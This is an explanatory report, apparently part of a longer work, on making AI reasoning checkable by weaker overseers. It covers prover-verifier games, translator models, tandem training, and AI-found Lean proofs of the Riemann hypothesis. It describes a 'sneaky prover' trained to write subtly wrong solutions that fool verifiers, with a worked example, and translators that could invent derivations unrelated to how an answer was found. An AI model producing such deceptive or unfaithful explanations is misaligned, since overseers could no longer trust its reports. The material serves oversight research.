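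The 20-percentage-point gap is specific to this method, and some of it may have little to do with legibility. Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate may be too pessimistic because the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. The human test measured how easy solutions are to check in a hurry, and readers with ten minutes might have coped better with the long ones.

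Training a model to write for a small verifier also made its solutions easier for the human contractors to check, even though they took no part in the training. This surprised the researchers. It is the most useful result for oversight, since small models are much cheaper than human reviewers. The result may depend on the details of the game. In another version, the prover was given no role and tried only to get a high score from the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's judgements.

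The sneaky prover improved too. In one example from late in training, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is that it divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. Rounding up then gives four gallons instead of three, so each person's share comes out as $100 instead of $75.

In the pilot, contractors caught fewer of the subtly wrong solutions in later rounds. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. But the two provers are the same model given different instructions, so a developer who released the helpful prover would also release the one trained to write subtly wrong solutions.

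### Much smaller and equal-sized verifiers

Training went much the same way with verifiers from a thousandth to about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars.

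When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but again hard to read. The verifier also did not become harder to fool from round to round.

Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned the training for these sizes, which may explain both failures. They also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A large verifier may also put little pressure on the prover to write plainly, because it can follow text that people can't. If a verifier does need some minimum ability to check the work, human readers could fall below it as models improve.

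### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer and training another to explain it. Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only to get correct answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working, and rewrote the working as a solution that was easier to check.

The translator still played a game against a verifier. In its honest role, it had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it had to argue for a wrong answer, and the researchers gave it the correct one so that it could avoid giving that answer.

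| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

Translation changed the score by about one problem. Keeping the score steady was easy, because the translator could read the solver's answer and only had to copy it, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee ran no human test of whether the translations were easier to check, but they report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured.

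One of the paper's examples gives some reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the honest translation calculates 126 and then states the answer as 168, without the addition. The sneaky translation shows the same working but gives the answer as 126, so a reader has to supply the missing step to find out which is right. The honest translation is shorter than the solver's solution but arguably harder to check.

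The comparison with the earlier method is also loose, and the 22.3% is not a repetition of Kirchner and colleagues' 60%. Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, as solver and translator. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters, a much narrower gap than in the original experiment. They also changed the reward and the learning algorithm, and stopped the earlier method after four rounds.

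They suggest another possible cause of the tax, which is that the earlier method made the prover write its proof without reasoning first. A fairer test would let a single prover think in a private draft before it writes a solution for the verifier. If its accuracy recovered, the tax would have come from the lack of a draft, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

Translation also takes computation. The translator could write up to 2,048 tokens, the same limit as the solver. A developer with a fixed amount of computation could have used those tokens for a second attempt at the problem, so part of the legibility tax may have shifted from lower accuracy to more computation.

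### Other ways to train for a weaker reader

Later experiments with newer models found smaller losses in accuracy. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning off partway and had other models finish it. The first model earned a reward when the others reached its answer. Training on this reward alone lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in one model and 2.2 in another. Adding a reward for correct answers did not solve the problem, because the two rewards competed.

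The researchers then trained for correctness in a separate step that adjusted only the final answer, much as Kim and Lee separate solving from explaining. Accuracy rose above its starting level, but the models still scored about 1.0 and 1.6 points below versions trained only for correctness, averaged over the four tests.

In tandem training, a strong model and a frozen weaker one take turns at random writing a solution, so the strong model succeeds only if the weaker one can continue from what it wrote. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained this way on GSM8K stopped using a special arithmetic notation that was unfamiliar to the weaker model. Use of the notation fell from 99% of its answers to none within 20 updates.

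Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Working alone with four attempts at each problem, the tandem-trained model solved 54.85%, compared with 55.56% for a model trained in the ordinary way. The standard error of each figure is about 2 points, so the experiment detected no loss of accuracy. When the weaker partner took every other step, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the ordinary one kept 94.3%. Tandem training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training. A simpler method, penalising the strong model for writing differently from the weak one, lowered the score by more than five points when the penalty was strong.

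Jiao and colleagues did not test human readers either. Their weaker partner model was a copy of the strong model from before training, so it may follow the strong model's habits more easily than a person would.

Without such training, capable models don't necessarily write for weaker readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models partial reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the small models then reached the right answer. The more accurate models tended to give less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first, so high accuracy doesn't rule out helpful reasoning.

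### What a translation leaves open

Like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, a translation can be correct and easy to check without describing how the model found the answer. Kim and Lee's prompt tells the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward tests only whether it keeps the final answer. If the solver had remembered the answer from its training data, the translator could invent a neat derivation, and nothing in training would penalise it. (Translating what a model knows internally, as in the thought experiment about the diamond, is a different and harder problem.)

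For some purposes, it doesn't matter how a model reached an answer. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, call this "verifiability without transparency". For example, suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. A person can choose a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, each check has at least a one-half chance of exposing the error. The chance that five checks all miss it is at most 1/32, or about 3%, however the model tries to mislead the person. A trained verifier offers no such guarantee. People also make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues point out that every extra check is another chance to reject a true claim.

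Checking a model's answer does little to help an overseer predict what the model will do next, and even the original working may be a poor guide. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted models from each step of their written reasoning to measure how much the step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one solution, a remark about rechecking the problem setup made no difference, but a similar remark about the position of one point led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text did far worse than the measurements would allow.

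Du and colleagues also found that a small model's "thinking mode" helped mainly on problems where the right answer was already likely before the first written step. The share of responses where this was the case rose from 24% to 61%. A translator working from the written steps could argue well for the answer but would have little information about where it came from.

### Problems without known answers

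Both Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee needed problems with known answers, because their software labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the one on file. This limits the method on questions that nobody has answered, where overseers need it most. A solution with a mistake in the middle also counts as correct if it ends on the right number. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained on many subjects with known answers would stay legible in other subjects, but they could not test this because they used only one dataset.

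Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) removed part of this requirement in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict the scores without seeing a reference solution. At first the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing invented faults, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. In the last two iterations, software labelled new proofs by running the verifier many times, without human scores.

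With a great deal of computation, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs, so specialists could evidently follow them. The experiment is less informative about weaker readers, because the proof writer and the verifier came from the same model. This resembles the equal-sized pairing that produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions for Kirchner and colleagues. The verifier also learned its standards from examples marked by people who could tell good proofs from bad ones. Software that checks formal proofs doesn't need such examples and is close to a perfect verifier, provided someone can state the problem in a formal language.

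## Computer-checked proofs found by AI, and whether people can follow them

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics faster than people could read the solutions. Mathematicians accepted some of the proofs before anyone understood them, because a computer had checked every step. These proofs are evidence about whether people can follow results that they had failed to find themselves.

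### What Lean checks

Most of the proofs use Lean, a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. It is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

A textbook might prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing the numbers as k + k and m + m, so that their sum is (k + m) + (k + m). In Lean, this simple rearrangement needs a justification from the laws of addition. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that authors can take such laws from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

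A small program called the kernel checks every finished proof. The kernel could contain bugs, so Lean's developers advise also running independently written checkers. When AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche, described in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Con-leche comes with a formal proof, assuming only set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

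A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean would reject any proof of it, but would accept a proof of a botched statement that happened to be true. Buzzard also looked at the hundreds of AI-generated papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

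### Certainty and understanding

Mathematicians had already argued about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. The computer then verified that if it contained any of these arrangements, it could be shrunk to a smaller map that also needs five colours, which contradicts its being the smallest.

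Anyone can follow this strategy, parts of which date from the nineteenth century. The difficulty was the number of cases. Even a simpler proof from 1997 used a computer to check 633 arrangements.

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People also wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He thought mathematicians' real product was human understanding, and that proofs were valuable largely because they contributed to it.

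In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use. The two kinds of proof used to be produced together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first having some of the key ideas. They argue that a problem isn't really solved until it has both.

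How much people lose by not understanding a proof depends on why they wanted the result. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true loses little. But Tao (2026) pointed out in September that a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow was never important for its direct applications. Mathematicians hoped that solving it would lead to further advances, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem for that purpose.

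### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all its zeros have real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. For example, it implies that the standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is off by less than 550. The estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498.

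On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, that covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions. Alpöge set the direction by analogy with a simpler problem, but Claude did much of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge was not an expert.

The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, and came without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

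The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, had also accepted the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the files contain the whole claim, so people could trust the result after reading a tiny part of the code.

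A more readable attempt on the same problem was less successful. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after Vakil posted the draft, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

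On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a compact edition of Alpöge's proof that has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports computer checks of both proofs. The two have identical theorem statements and depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and six checking programs accepted the compact edition. Sernau also posted an edition meant for readers, about four times as long as the compact one.

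### What mathematicians can follow so far

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components, with most of the difficulty in a single estimate. The estimate concerns G(x), a combination of sums that measure how far the primes up to x depart from their expected distribution. For any small ε, it gives the upper limit

G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be as large as one likes.

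The step from this estimate to the hypothesis uses well-understood methods. Roughly speaking, a zero with real part 0.7 would make G(x) swing by about x^0.7. If ε is 0.01, the limit is x^0.59, which the swings would eventually exceed, so no such zero exists. The same reasoning rules out every zero with real part greater than ½. Any zero with real part less than ½ would have a mirror image with real part greater than ½, so all the zeros must lie on the line.

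The estimate itself is much harder to prove. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the hypothesis for curves. To limit the number of points of a certain kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

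N ≤ D/m

With a degree of 1,000 and zeros repeated 10 times, there can be at most 100 points.

Repeated zeros are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because finding them involves derivatives and it is unclear what the derivative of a whole number would be. The proof imitates repeated zeros with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √x lifts, or about a million for a sum over the numbers up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians.

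The proof used familiar tools in an unfamiliar way. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) thought on a first look that it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and other fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared five Lean proofs and found that this one was spread over the most fields, effectively 12 out of 35. It also had the largest share of links between fields, at 29%. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by name, so the figures are rough. He adds that, as far as mathematicians could tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

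This is only weak evidence that capable systems converge on human concepts, because Claude learned from human mathematics and had to build everything in Lean from definitions in a library that people had written.

By early December, no complete readable account existed. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both authors could explain how the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but neither had a readable proof of the estimate itself. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk reported in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved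 the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that extracting the proof's ideas would take years.

### A shorter proof

People understood another AI proof from the same month much sooner. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from 2009, is about polynomials that turn a list of bits into a number between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is, roughly, how much flipping that bit tends to change the result. The conjecture is that for some fixed positive constants c and k, every such polynomial p of degree d has a variable with

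influence ≥ c × (Var(p)/d)ᵏ

where Var(p) is the variance of the result over random inputs. In a majority vote among 101 people who vote at random, each vote decides the outcome only about 8% of the time, but the polynomial for the outcome has degree 101. The conjecture implies that a polynomial can't make every influence tiny unless its degree is high or its result hardly varies.

Low-degree polynomials describe quantum algorithms that read little of their input. If such a polynomial always has an influential bit, an ordinary computer can read the influential bits one by one and soon predict the result for most inputs. The conjecture therefore rules out a class of large quantum speedups. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that most experts did not expect such speedups to exist.

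David Turturean found the proof using a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model. Blanc, Docter and colleagues then worked to understand it, with some help from Anthropic's public models. Their exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), is about 27 pages and is dated 7 November, the day before Aaronson's post. Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

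The exposition has four main steps and connects each to existing research. For instance, it relates a lemma about determinants to Reimer's butterfly lemma. Blanc and colleagues accepted weaker exponents than those in the original proof to make the ideas clearer, but their version still proves the conjecture.

| Problem | Length of proof | Human understanding by 5 December 2026 | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
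| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean, cut to 76,000 in five days | Outline and final steps, but no complete readable account after 15 days | Established tools from many fields, used in a surprising way |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | About 27 pages in the human exposition | Experts understood it by early November | New lemmas with close links to known results |

### Whether the proofs had to be hard to read

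A proof's length in lines is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. In September, Anthropic used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the proof follows a human exposition from 1995. Specialists had understood that argument for decades, so the length came from translating it into Lean.

Much of the Riemann proof's length was also unnecessary, since Sernau's version proves the same theorems with less than half a percent of the code. Alpöge noticed that one huge written draft began by explaining that a real number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½. Such padding probably arises because a proof doesn't have to be short or clear to pass the checker.

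Bad writing can also make a proof harder to follow than its ideas require. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thought the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". According to a comment quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a reader asked Claude for a better-written version and got one.

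Tao's post of 20 November lists three AI-assisted results announced that day, all involving Alpöge: a human-readable proof about fluid flow, a second proof that was technically readable but still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. How readable each proof was depended partly on how much work people had put into writing it up.

This evidence suggests that much of the difficulty in reading the proofs came from how AI found and wrote them. It doesn't yet show that people can follow everything the Riemann proof needs. The compact edition is still far longer than most mathematical papers, and the estimate that Rubinstein and Holtz left unproved may have a simple explanation or none. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof can't settle this, because an easy proof of one theorem doesn't imply that another theorem has one.

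Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Suppose a program could calculate, from a statement's length, how long its shortest proof could be if it had one. A computer could then try every proof up to that length to decide whether the statement was provable, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. This argument doesn't identify which theorems have such long proofs, but a system able to prove them would sometimes produce proofs that nobody could read in full. Even then, as with the four-colour theorem, people might understand the strategy and leave the cases to a computer.

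### Work without a checker

Sernau and Claude could safely discard more than 99% of the code in the Riemann proof because a computer running Lean could confirm within hours that the rest still proved the same theorems. If an AI shortened a 10,000-page plan for reorganising a hospital to 50 pages, no program could confirm that the short plan would have the same effects.

Even in mathematics, this assurance covers only the formal proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's fluid-flow result in September did not match the written one. A reader who follows a clear written argument and sees that Lean verified the theorem could wrongly assume that Lean checked that argument. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers could mislead a reader in a similar way.

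Mathematics also has unusually exact goals. Experts agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof of it. Buzzard describes a harder case, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated ones. Most work outside mathematics has no formal statement to check, which limits the use of formal verification in overseeing AI.

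Overseers also have less time than mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis is so important that many experts would spend months or years studying a computer-checked proof of it, and the delay would do little harm because the check would already have made the theorem certain. Someone who has to approve an AI's plan within days has no such certainty about the plan.
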